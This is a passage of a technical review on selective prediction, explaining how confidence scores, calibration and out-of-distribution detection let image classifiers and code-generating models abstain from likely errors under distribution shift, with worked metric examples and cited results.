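# Can code-generating models flag their own errors on unfamiliar code? What research on image classifiers predicts and what tests on code show

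## What abstention means and how it is measured

A code-generating model is a neural network, today usually a large language model, that writes program text from a description in ordinary language. It learns from code that existed before a cutoff date, and developers then use it with code written later. For example, a developer might ask for a function that calls a library whose newest version came out after the cutoff. The model may well produce plausible code that calls a method the library's maintainers have since renamed. The developer could find the error by running tests, if there are any, or by reading the code closely. It would be easier to have the model produce a confidence score with each program and discard any program that scores below a threshold. The question is whether that rule still works when the code is unfamiliar.

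Machine learning researchers call such a rule selective prediction, or prediction with a reject option. C. K. Chow studied it for character recognition in 1957, and most modern experiments concern image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The same definitions apply to code, except for what counts as correct. A classifier's answer is correct if it matches the label on file for the image. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) follows the usual convention for code and counts a program as correct if it passes all the tests for its problem.

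### Coverage, selective risk and ranking

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, set out the standard form. A predictor f produces an output for an input x, a function κ gives that output a confidence score, and someone picks a threshold θ:

answer f(x) if κ(x) ≥ θ; otherwise abstain.

For an image classifier, κ is usually the highest class probability. A program is a long string of tokens, so there are several candidates for a code model's κ. Campos and colleagues, for example, tried the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether its own program is correct. κ only has to rank outputs, so it doesn't need to be a probability.

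Two quantities describe what happens at a given threshold:

coverage = (outputs with κ ≥ θ) / (all outputs)

selective risk = (wrong outputs with κ ≥ θ) / (outputs with κ ≥ θ)

An evaluation needs both risk and coverage, because a system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. Rejected outputs don't count toward the risk, but they still create work, because someone has to write the function by hand or run the slow tests after all.

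Take ten programs from one model, sorted by confidence. Three of them are wrong, at ranks 6, 9 and 10.

| Rank | Confidence | Outcome | Coverage if the cut falls here | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.96 | right | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0 |
| 4 | 0.94 | right | 40% | 0 |
| 5 | 0.92 | right | 50% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | wrong | 60% | 1/6 |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 70% | 1/7 |
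| 8 | 0.72 | right | 80% | 1/8 |
| 9 | 0.55 | wrong | 90% | 2/9 |
| 10 | 0.45 | wrong | 100% | 3/10 |

A threshold of 0.90 accepts five programs, all of them correct. Accepting everything gives an error rate of 3/10. Plotting the last two columns against each other gives the risk-coverage curve. The error rate does not always fall as the threshold rises. Going from 80% coverage to 60% raises it from 1/8 to 1/6, because the cut removes two correct programs and keeps the wrong one at rank 6. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) shows the same pattern in a real model, an accurate image classifier whose error rate stayed above 5% at every coverage and rose again when the model answered only its most confident cases.

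To compare methods, researchers squeeze the curve into one number, the area under it (AURC). On a finite test set, as *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains, this is just an average:

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

where Rₖ is the selective risk when the model answers only its k most confident cases. Lower is better, and the ten programs give 0.096. A useful point of comparison, which *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies to a chemistry problem, is a score that rejects outputs in arbitrary order. Its expected risk equals the overall error rate at every coverage, so its AURC here would be 0.30.

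The other common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For error detection it has a simple reading in terms of pairs:

AUROC = (right–wrong pairs in which the right output has the higher confidence) / (all right–wrong pairs)

with ties counting half. Seven right programs and three wrong ones make 21 pairs. The errors at ranks 9 and 10 sit below all seven right programs, which gives 14 pairs in the correct order. The error at rank 6 sits below five right programs and above two, which gives five more. So AUROC is 19/21, or about 0.90, where a coin flip would get 0.5.

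AUROC says nothing about how often the model is wrong in the first place, and for someone deciding whether to use a tool that matters a great deal. AURC does reflect accuracy, but it has a defect of its own. An error near the top of the list enters almost every term of the average, and enters the early terms with a tiny denominator. In a list of ten, one error at rank 1 adds 0.29 to the AURC and one at rank 10 adds 0.01. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, propose dividing the accepted errors by all outputs instead of by accepted outputs. The area under the resulting curve (AUGRC) then splits neatly, with a for accuracy:

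AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

The first term is the part of the score due to imperfect ranking, and the second is what would remain with perfect ranking. For the ten programs they are 0.02 and 0.045, so most of the score comes from the model being wrong three times in ten. A model can have a better AUROC than another and still score far worse overall. One with 99% accuracy and a poor AUROC of 0.6 scores about 0.004, while one with 50% accuracy and an excellent AUROC of 0.9 scores 0.15. The choice of metric can also change which confidence scores rank highest. When Traub and colleagues switched from AURC to AUGRC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six image datasets.

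A model often writes several programs for the same problem, which complicates the measurement. Suppose programs 1 to 5 are attempts at an easy problem and programs 6 to 10 are attempts at a hard one. The hard problem has six right–wrong pairs, and the score orders only four of them correctly, or 0.67. The pooled figure of 0.90 is higher largely because the score separates the easy problem from the hard one. That helps a developer decide which problems need checking, but it is much less useful for choosing among the five attempts at the hard problem. When Campos and colleagues moved their correctness predictors to a new programming language, pooled AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.81, while AUROC within problems was between 0.58 and 0.64.

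### Calibration

People often run the ability to rank errors together with calibration, which is a different property. A score is calibrated if its face value is honest: of 100 outputs with confidence 0.8, about 80 are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the ideal as

P(output is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The usual measure of the departure from it is expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share that is right, and averages the gaps by bin size:

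ECE = Σ (size of bin / n) · |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

With bins 0.2 wide, the ten programs fall into three of them. Six programs have confidence above 0.8, averaging 0.93, and five of the six are right, a gap of 0.10. Two average 0.75 and are both right, a gap of 0.25. Two average 0.50 and are both wrong, a gap of 0.50. The weighted sum is 0.21. (Ten outputs are far too few for a serious estimate, but the arithmetic is the same with ten thousand.)

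Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking correct programs above incorrect ones, and vice versa. If all ten programs receive a confidence of 0.70, the scores are perfectly calibrated because 70% of the programs are correct, but AUROC is 0.5 because the scores are identical. Dividing the original scores by 100 raises ECE to 0.69 but leaves AUROC at 19/21. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) explain in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* that selective prediction depends on relative confidence, while calibration depends on absolute confidence.

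Calibration matters mostly when a developer has no checked outputs to use in choosing a threshold, and so has to assume that outputs scored 0.90 are right nine times in ten. With a few hundred checked outputs, the developer can read a good threshold off the risk-coverage curve, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

### Threshold failure and ranking failure

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit a model or threshold and the data the system receives in use. For example, the developer might choose the threshold of 0.90 on familiar code, where it accepts five programs, all correct, and then the library changes.

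In a threshold failure, confidence rises but the order of the outputs stays the same. Suppose the ten scores become 0.995, 0.99, 0.985, 0.98, 0.975, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91 and 0.80, with the errors still at ranks 6, 9 and 10. The old threshold now accepts nine programs, two of which are wrong, so the developer gets a 22% error rate after expecting almost no errors. The risk-coverage curve is unchanged. A developer with some checked outputs from the new library could raise the threshold to 0.97 and again accept five programs with no errors.

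In a ranking failure, the scores look the same as before, but the errors are at ranks 1, 4 and 8. The threshold again accepts five programs, and two of them are wrong, so the selective risk is 2/5. That is worse than the 3/10 the developer would get by accepting everything. Moving the threshold does not help much, because the lowest risk at any coverage is 2/7.

| | Familiar code | Threshold failure | Ranking failure |
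|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks of the errors | 6, 9, 10 | 6, 9, 10 | 1, 4, 8 |
| Programs accepted at 0.90 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Selective risk at 0.90 | 0 | 2/9 | 2/5 |
| Selective risk at 50% coverage | 0 | 0 | 2/5 |
| AUROC | 19/21 | 19/21 | 7/21 |
| AURC | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.436 |

Both cases hold accuracy at 70% to separate the effects. Real shifts usually lower accuracy as well, and the two failures can occur together. For example, Kamath and colleagues trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on SQuAD mixed with questions from other sources. The model's confidence dropped on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. At a confidence of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time on the other questions.

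This kind of overconfidence need not hurt the ranking when all the test questions are unfamiliar, but it does when familiar questions are mixed in, because an unfamiliar answer at 0.65 outranks a familiar answer at 0.60 that is much more likely to be right. So a shift that would cause only a threshold failure when all inputs are new can cause a ranking failure when old and new inputs are mixed. Everyday coding requests are probably closer to the mixed case, since most concern things the model has seen thousands of times and a few concern last month's release.

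### What recalibration can and cannot change

An obvious response to bad confidence scores is to recalibrate them: collect some checked outputs and fit a function g that maps the raw score to something more honest. If g is strictly increasing, this cannot alter the risk-coverage curve. The proof takes one line. For any threshold θ,

κ(x) ≥ θ exactly when g(κ(x)) ≥ g(θ),

so every set of outputs that the old score could accept, the new score accepts at the threshold g(θ), and no new sets become available. The curve, AURC and AUROC all stay where they were. Platt scaling, which passes the raw score z through the logistic function of az + b, is strictly increasing whenever a is positive. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that never goes down. It can merge neighbouring outputs into ties, which loses some detail, but it cannot swap them.

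For the ten programs, recalibration on data from the new library could fix the threshold failure by making 0.90 mean what the developer thought it meant. It would not fix the ranking failure, because the program with the highest confidence score would still be wrong, even though its score would be more accurate.

Temperature scaling looks like another increasing rescaling, and with more than two classes it isn't one. The method divides all of a network's raw class scores, its logits, by a constant T before turning them into probabilities. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, give the equivalent form in terms of the original probabilities, with β = 1/T:

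new pᵢ = pᵢ^β / (p₁^β + … + p_K^β)

Temperature scaling keeps the order of the classes within a single input, so the model's answers do not change. It can, however, change the order of top probabilities across inputs. Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 to the classes for input A, and 0.62, 0.19 and 0.19 for input B. It is more confident on B. At T = 2, the top probability falls to 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B, so the model is now more confident on A. Raising the temperature increases small probabilities proportionally the most, so the top probability falls further when the input has several unlikely alternatives than when it has one likely alternative.

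Temperature scaling can make abstention better or worse. Cattelan and Silva rescale AURC so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1. Ordinary temperature scaling improved one ImageNet classifier's score from 0.440 to 0.351 and slightly worsened another's, from 0.184 to 0.185. Temperature has no effect when inputs are ranked by their largest logit instead of their largest probability, because dividing every logit by the same positive constant doesn't change the order.

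A correction that uses more than the score can also reorder outputs. Kamath and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether an answer was right from the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer. Some of the training questions were unfamiliar to the model and came from a different source than the test questions. On a test set that mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions, the classifier let the system answer 56% of them at 80% accuracy, compared with 48% using the raw probability. The advantage nearly vanished when the questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar, as one would expect if the raw probability is mainly unreliable for comparing familiar questions with unfamiliar ones.

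### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Misclassification detection means giving a model's wrong outputs lower confidence than its right ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising that an input is unlike the training data, regardless of the model's output. Papers report AUROC for both, which can cause confusion. AUROC measures how well a score separates right outputs from wrong ones in misclassification detection, and familiar inputs from shifted ones in OOD detection.

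Relying on an OOD detector can make a model abstain too often or too rarely. The question-answering model of Kamath and colleagues still got 40% to 50% of answers right on most of the unfamiliar datasets, so rejecting everything unfamiliar would discard many correct answers. Models also make many mistakes on inputs that resemble their training data, as with the ten programs on familiar code, and the detector misses these because it flags only unfamiliar inputs.

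There is evidence that distribution shifts can make code models less accurate and still be hard to detect. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Representation Drift of Code Models under Software Distribution Shifts*, tested five code models on programs whose syntactic structure differed from the training set. On one collection of Python programs, accuracy fell by 12.6 to 15.7 percentage points. Across the classification tasks with that kind of shift, all nine OOD detectors tested had an average AUROC below 0.59, where 0.5 is chance. These results are only loosely comparable, because the AUROC averages also cover datasets on which the shift did little harm or even raised accuracy, but detectors that close to chance are still of very little use to a developer.

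### Kinds of shift in code

Researchers have studied at least seven kinds:

- Time: the code is newer than the training data. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *CodeS*, a benchmark of shifted programs, hold out the latest submissions to each programming-contest task.
- Project: the code comes from a different code base. *Estimating Predictive Uncertainty Under Program Data Distribution Shift* (2021) pairs up different Java projects to create this shift.
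- Author: a different programmer, with different habits, writes code for the same task or project.
- Programming language: Campos and colleagues fit a predictor on programs in one of Python, C++ and Java and test it on another.
- Library version: the functions that the code calls have changed their names, arguments or behaviour. Shi and colleagues treat this as a form of time shift, though it can hit an old project on the day it upgrades.
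- Syntax structure: the program does the same job with a differently shaped syntax tree, the nested structure a parser builds from the text. Hu and colleagues also define a token shift, in which the names and symbols differ in frequency.
- Difficulty: the problems get harder, though nothing about them need look new. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, found on multiple-choice questions that a mild change in the mix of groups could make a single threshold exceed its error limit in up to 47% of trials.

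The kinds of shift overlap, and it also matters which part of the system was fitted on different data. When Campos and colleagues move from Python to Java, the shift affects the small predictor they fitted on Python, but the underlying language model was almost certainly trained on a great deal of both languages. The developer with the new library is in a harder position, because the model that wrote the function and the threshold meant to catch its mistakes are both out of date.

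## What experiments on image classifiers found

Most of the evidence on abstention comes from image classifiers, partly because they are easy to test. Every test image has a label, so a computer can grade fifty thousand answers automatically, and researchers can create a distribution shift by blurring the images. Many studies use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, or ImageNet, which contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

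### The highest class probability

The last layer of a classifier computes one logit per class, and the softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into positive numbers that sum to one:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K))

The simplest confidence score is the largest pₖ, the maximum softmax probability, which the classifier already computes. But the exponential magnifies small differences between logits, so the largest probability is often high even when the input is nonsense. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that when a classifier of handwritten digits was fed random noise, its top probability averaged 91%.

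They then asked a more modest question: is the top probability lower for wrong answers than for right ones?

| Test images | Error rate | Average confidence on wrong answers | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.66 | 0.87 |

The CIFAR-10 network's confidence scores are misleading at face value, since its mistakes had an average confidence of 80%. But what matters for abstention is how the scores rank answers, and in pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence 93% of the time.

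Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the coverage such a ranking allows at a target error rate, meaning the share of images the network still answers. They set the threshold on half of a held-out set, with a statistical safety margin, and measured coverage on the other half.

| Target error rate | Coverage on CIFAR-10 | Coverage on CIFAR-100 | Coverage on ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 79% | – | – |
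| 2% | 85% | 21% | 26% |
| 5% | 96% | 45% | 49% |
| 10% | – | 60% | 65% |
| 20% | – | 78% | 87% |

The measured error rate stayed below the target in all of these cases. The CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6.5% of all images, and skipping a fifth of the images cut its error rate roughly sevenfold. Harder collections require skipping more images. On ImageNet, lowering the error rate from 10% to 2% means skipping more than half of the images the network still classified at 10%.

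Those figures come from a few networks of one era. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, ran the same kind of test on 523 publicly available ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88, with a median of 0.85. For comparison, they put people's AUROC at judging their own answers in psychology experiments at roughly 0.60 to 0.75, though the tasks were quite different. The best model, a vision transformer, answered 47% of the images at 99% accuracy, and no other type of network exceeded 30% at that accuracy.

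Across the 523 models, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC (0.03). How a model was trained mattered more. Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate another network's outputs, almost always raised AUROC, even when the imitated network was poor at ranking its errors. Galil and colleagues leave open why this happens.

### Other ways to score an answer

The logit margin is the gap between the two largest logits, which is the same as the logarithm of the ratio between the two largest probabilities:

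margin = z₍₁₎ − z₍₂₎ = ln(p₍₁₎ / p₍₂₎)

The margin between the two highest logits ignores all the other classes, which can make a large difference when there are a thousand classes. Suppose a network gives one image's top class a probability of 0.60 and its second class 0.001, with the rest spread thinly over the other 998 classes. For another image, the top two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.34. The maximum softmax probability ranks the second image higher, but the margin ranks the first higher, at 6.4 compared with 0.65 for the second. The margin's ranking seems right, because no other class comes close to the first image's top class in probability.

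Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Dropout sampling leaves it on after training, when it would normally be off, and runs the same image through the network many times. Each pass gives a slightly different answer, and the confidence score can be the average probability of the top class or the negative of that probability's variance across passes. The idea is that an unreliable answer will change when parts of the network are switched off.

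Results for dropout sampling are mixed. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured confidence by the variance across dropout samples. On both CIFAR datasets, this gave almost the same risk-coverage curves as the plain softmax, but on ImageNet at 60% coverage the error rate was more than 20%, compared with 10% for the softmax. Galil and colleagues scored answers by the entropy of the probabilities averaged over 30 dropout passes, and AUROC consistently fell.

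A deep ensemble needs several complete networks. One trains the same design M times from different random starting weights and averages the outputs:

p̄ₖ = (pₖ from network 1 + … + pₖ from network M) / M

Suppose five networks each choose between two classes. Three give 0.95 to "cat" and two give 0.95 to "fox". Each network looks confident, but the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.95 + 2 × 0.05) / 5 = 0.59. No single network's output shows this disagreement, so an ensemble can reorder answers in ways that rescaling one network's score cannot. An ensemble of M networks also takes M times as much computation to train and run as a single network.

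Distance scores use the network's internal features, usually the list of numbers h that reaches its last layer. One common version, the Mahalanobis distance, compares h with the average features μ_c of each class in the training data, taking into account how much the features normally vary (their covariance Σ):

distance = smallest value over classes c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

A large distance means low confidence. Another version measures the distance to the nearest few training examples. Both mainly measure how unusual an image is. An ordinary photograph of an animal that looks halfway between a dog and a wolf may be close to many training images and still get the wrong label.

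### Repairing a weak score

One of the worst scores in the collection of 523 belonged to EfficientNet-V2-XL, the accurate classifier whose error rate stayed above 5% at every coverage. Cattelan and Silva tried to repair it without retraining it, together with 83 other ImageNet classifiers. Their most effective method subtracts the average logit μ from each logit, divides by the overall size of the result, and takes the largest value:

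score = (z₍₁₎ − μ) / (|z₁ − μ|^p + … + |z_K − μ|^p)^(1/p)

Only the exponent p needs tuning, and fewer than 500 labelled ImageNet images were enough to tune it. The table gives the rescaled AURC, where 0 means a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. VGG16 is an older, less accurate network.

| Confidence score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.440 | 0.184 |
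| The same, temperature tuned for calibration | 0.351 | 0.185 |
| The same, temperature tuned for AURC | 0.196 | 0.184 |
| Largest logit | 0.768 | 0.338 |
| Logit margin | 0.194 | 0.205 |
| Normalised largest logit | 0.169 | 0.202 |

The repair works very well on one network and does nothing for the other. It noticeably helped 58 of the 84 classifiers. For the other 26, the plain softmax was already as good as anything Cattelan and Silva tried. They recommend testing both the repair and the plain softmax on labelled data and keeping the better one.

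Traub and colleagues pointed out that AURC gives a lot of weight to confident errors. EfficientNet's problem was confident errors, so the drop in AURC from 0.440 to 0.169 may overstate how much the repair helped. But the repaired EfficientNet could also answer 55% of the images with a 2% error rate, which it could not reach at any coverage before.

The classifiers that gained most had poor scores because they were underconfident, not overconfident. They gave too much probability to classes that had no chance, like the network that spread 0.40 over 998 of them. Cattelan and Silva suspected training methods such as label smoothing, which teaches the network to treat no answer as completely certain, but they had not established the cause.

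This also explains why temperature scaling, a calibration method, usually improved AUROC in tests by Galil and colleagues. Models tended to gain when the procedure picked a temperature below 1 and to lose when it picked one above 1. Lowering the temperature T shrinks the probabilities of very unlikely classes much faster than that of the runner-up. Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) prove in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that as T approaches 0, the ranking becomes that of the logit margin. At T = 0.5, the image with 0.60 and no strong runner-up rises to more than 0.99, while the image with 0.65 and a strong runner-up rises only to 0.79. A low temperature therefore helps a network that spreads probability over very unlikely classes, and a high one increases that spread.

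Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, put these results in a more general frame. A classifier with overall accuracy a and a perfect ranking would accept all its right answers first, so that

best possible accuracy at coverage c = 1 if c ≤ a, and a/c if c > a.

They bound the distance between a real classifier and this ideal by a sum of five terms: labels that the image does not determine, a model too weak for the task, errors in the ranking, the noise of a finite sample, and a remainder that includes distribution shift. Calibration that only stretches or squeezes the scores barely changes the ranking term. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the ranking unchanged, and only richer methods that use the network's features improved the ranking meaningfully. The temperature scaling result differs from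 that of Galil and colleagues, but both results could hold because temperature scaling helps some networks a great deal and others not at all.

### Corrupted images

In the experiments so far, the test images resembled the training images. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at five levels of severity, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They fitted temperature scaling on clean images, as a developer would have to do in practice. The ensemble had ten networks. The table shows the expected calibration error for the median distorted test set and for the one at the upper quartile, where calibration was worse.

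| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling on clean images | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout sampling | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling gave well-calibrated scores on clean and slightly damaged images. Its calibration error rose sharply as the damage increased, but was still lower than without temperature scaling. In a separate test on advertising data, Ovadia and colleagues replaced some category values with random new ones, roughly what happens when new product codes replace old ones. There, recalibrating before the change led to a higher median calibration error than not recalibrating, at 0.113 against 0.097.

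The ten-network ensemble's advantage was small on mild damage and large on severe damage. To test whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters. At medium and high severity, these did no better than the original single networks. Five networks gave most of the benefit of a large ensemble. Belghazi and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *What classifiers know what they don't?*, compared eight training methods on ImageNet-scale data. Ensembles were again among the two best methods for both familiar and unseen classes, along with MIMO, a single network that produces several predictions at once.

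It is less clear how much of this comes from better error detection. Ensembles were also more accurate on damaged images, and Cattelan and Silva cite several papers which argue that ensembles are simply better predictors and not especially good at estimating uncertainty. Users may not care why they accept fewer errors, but they shouldn't expect an ensemble to help much where averaging doesn't improve the answers.

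Ovadia and colleagues mostly measured calibration, so their results bear more on thresholds than on ranking. The most useful evidence on ranking again comes from Cattelan and Silva. They tuned their repaired score on clean ImageNet images, then tested it on damaged images and on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by the original procedure. Ranking got worse for every classifier on ImageNetV2, but the decline closely followed the drop in accuracy, and classifiers that ranked their errors well before the shift still ranked them well afterwards (the correlation was 0.98).

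One ResNet-50 gets 80.8% of clean images right. How many images can it answer after the shift while keeping that accuracy?

| Test images | Accuracy when answering everything | Coverage at 80.8% accuracy, softmax | Coverage, repaired score | Coverage, perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 69.8% | 76% | 79% | 86% |
| Damaged images, severity 2 of 5 | 58.9% | 52% | 59% | 73% |

The figures in the last column are 69.8 and 58.9 divided by 80.8, following the formula for a perfect ranking. A random ranking would never reach 80.8% accuracy, because its accuracy stays at 69.8% or 58.9% however few images it accepts. The scores therefore provide most of the benefit that a perfect ranking would, even on images damaged badly enough to double the error rate.

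These coverages assume that someone picks the threshold with labelled images from after the shift. Keeping the old rule doesn't help in this example, because the old rule was to answer everything, which gives 58.9% accuracy on the damaged images. In a more striking case, Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on DNA sequences from 10 classes of bacteria, with an accuracy of around 80%, and tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 new ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers with confidence of at least 0.9 were right. The test is harsh, because every answer about a new class has to be wrong, but a developer who expected at least 90% of those answers to be right would have greatly overestimated their accuracy.

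### Shift detectors as error detectors

One way to anticipate errors caused by unfamiliar inputs is to detect those inputs directly, which is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) argue that much OOD detection research is presented as a way to catch a classifier's mistakes but never tests whether the detectors catch them. The usual test even gives a detector credit for accepting a familiar image that the classifier gets wrong.

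They therefore compared methods from the separate research communities on the same task of catching wrong answers. The comparison covered six image collections and several kinds of shift: damaged images, new subtypes of known classes, and new classes. The table shows AURC (lower is better) for one vision transformer design on CIFAR-100, with confidence scored by the softmax and by the Mahalanobis distance, then a leading OOD detector.

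| Test images | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New subtypes of known classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Damaged | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes, from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes, from TinyImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
| New classes, house numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The distance score wins on two of the three sets of new classes and loses everywhere else. On new subtypes it is less than half as good. The pattern was similar across the study: the softmax, with or without dropout sampling, was best or close to best on familiar images and on every shift except new classes. OOD methods had a consistent lead only when the new classes came from a very different setting. (Rankings by AURC can be fragile when methods are close, as Traub and colleagues showed, so the small differences in the table deserve little weight.)

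Jaeger and colleagues also found that rounding can make the softmax look worse than it is, so some published methods may have beaten it only because of rounding. Computers usually store softmax probabilities with 32 bits, and at that precision many high probabilities round to exactly 1 and can no longer be ranked against each other. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the softmax's AUROC from 0.86 to 0.95.

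Softmax scores can fail to pick out the most reliable answers when some images belong to new classes. Liang and colleagues tested a classifier with 88.8% accuracy on ImageNet. They mixed the 50,000 ImageNet test images with 17,256 photographs of objects from none of the thousand classes, so about a quarter of the answers had to be wrong. With the softmax and most other scores, the error rate among accepted answers rose sharply as coverage approached zero, almost to the error rate at full coverage, so the answers with the very highest scores were hardly better than average. The logit margin and the distance to the nearest training examples did not have this problem, although the distance score was very sensitive to the number of neighbours counted.

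They explain the margin's advantage with a toy problem of four clusters of points in a plane. The margin rejects points near the boundary between two classes, whereas the softmax mostly rejects points near the centre, where all four classes meet, and accepts some next to a boundary. After a mild shift, the new errors are mostly near the boundaries, where the margin rejects them. A large shift mixes the clusters, and the margin's advantage disappears at high coverage.

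Dropout sampling showed the reverse pattern. It lowered AUROC for detecting errors in the study by Galil and colleagues, but their companion study found it good at recognising images from unseen classes. A score's success at one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at the other.

Newer work has not changed this picture much. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still calls shifts that change the inputs but not the possible labels an underexplored problem for selective classification. Such shifts matter most for code, where the task usually stays the same while the libraries and habits around it change.

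### From images to text

Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested the softmax score on text. It detected errors in judging whether film reviews were positive with an AUROC of 0.82, and errors in labelling the parts of speech in newspaper text with an AUROC of 0.96. The newspaper model was much worse at distinguishing blog posts from newspaper text, with an AUROC of 0.61, because the two are so similar. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten newsgroup topics and tested them on a mixture that included other topics. Ensembles again gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy, and temperature scaling did little to lower confidence on the unfamiliar text.

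Question answering is closer to writing code than image classification is. In the experiment by Kamath, Jia and Liang, the model answers by selecting a stretch of the passage, so there are many possible answers and they differ from one question to the next. Using the raw softmax probability to decide when to answer, the system could still answer 48% of the mixed familiar and unfamiliar questions at 80% accuracy. The small trained classifier did better, but the raw probability remained useful on text, even with unfamiliar questions in the mix. However, the model still chooses from a finite list, and its choice can be checked against a recorded answer.

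### Six predictions for code

If code models behave like image classifiers, six things should hold. The studies support them to different degrees.

1. The top output probability is a strong error detector. The basis is Hendrycks and Gimpel's AUROC of 0.87 to 0.97 on three image collections, and Galil and colleagues' range of 0.77 to 0.88 on ImageNet. "Strong" means hard to beat across many conditions, as Jaeger and colleagues found. It does not mean that the score is good for every network or that one can read it as a probability.

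2. Error ranking worsens with shift but stays useful. This rests mainly on Cattelan and Silva's tests with damaged and newly collected ImageNet images, where the loss followed the drop in accuracy. Shifts that introduce new classes can do more harm to the top of the ranking.

3. A threshold set before a shift no longer delivers its error rate. Ovadia and colleagues showed that confidence and accuracy drift apart as damage increases, including after recalibration on clean data. How far the error rate moves depends on the shift, and a mild one may do little.

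4. Recalibration that keeps the order of scores does not improve selection. This one is a matter of proof, and Rabanser and Papernot's analysis agrees with it. It doesn't cover temperature scaling with more than two classes, which can change the order and improved the ranking of many of Galil and colleagues' classifiers.

5. Ensembles help, most of all under shift. Ovadia and colleagues found this for accuracy and calibration on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did not measure AUROC for errors, so the prediction is weaker for ranking.

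6. Good OOD detectors need not be good error detectors. Jaeger and colleagues tested this directly, and OOD methods lost to the softmax on most shifts that left the classes unchanged. The exception is inputs for which every available answer is wrong, where recognising the unfamiliar input and catching the error come to the same thing.

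## How the correctness of a program differs from a class label

In the image experiments, a network chose one class from a fixed list, and its answer was correct if it matched the recorded label. A code model instead writes its answer, which could be any of a practically unlimited number of texts, and there is usually no reference answer that every correct program must match. These differences affect both what a model's confidence means and how reliable a measured error rate is.

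### Many texts for one program

Suppose a developer gives a model two problems. On problem A, the model assigns a total probability of 0.9 to nine correct programs that differ only in their variable names or the kind of loop they use. On problem B, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to a single incorrect program.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely behaviour | correct | wrong |
| Texts with that behaviour | nine, at 0.1 each | one, at 0.6 |
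| Probability of the behaviour | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability of the most likely text | 0.1 | 0.6 |

A tool that ranks answers by the probability of the most likely text will trust the wrong program in B long before any of the correct ones in A. An image classifier avoids this because it has one output per class, so nothing splits the probability of "cat". For code, one would have to add up the texts that behave alike. In the notation of Wei, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation*, the probability of behaviour s for prompt x is

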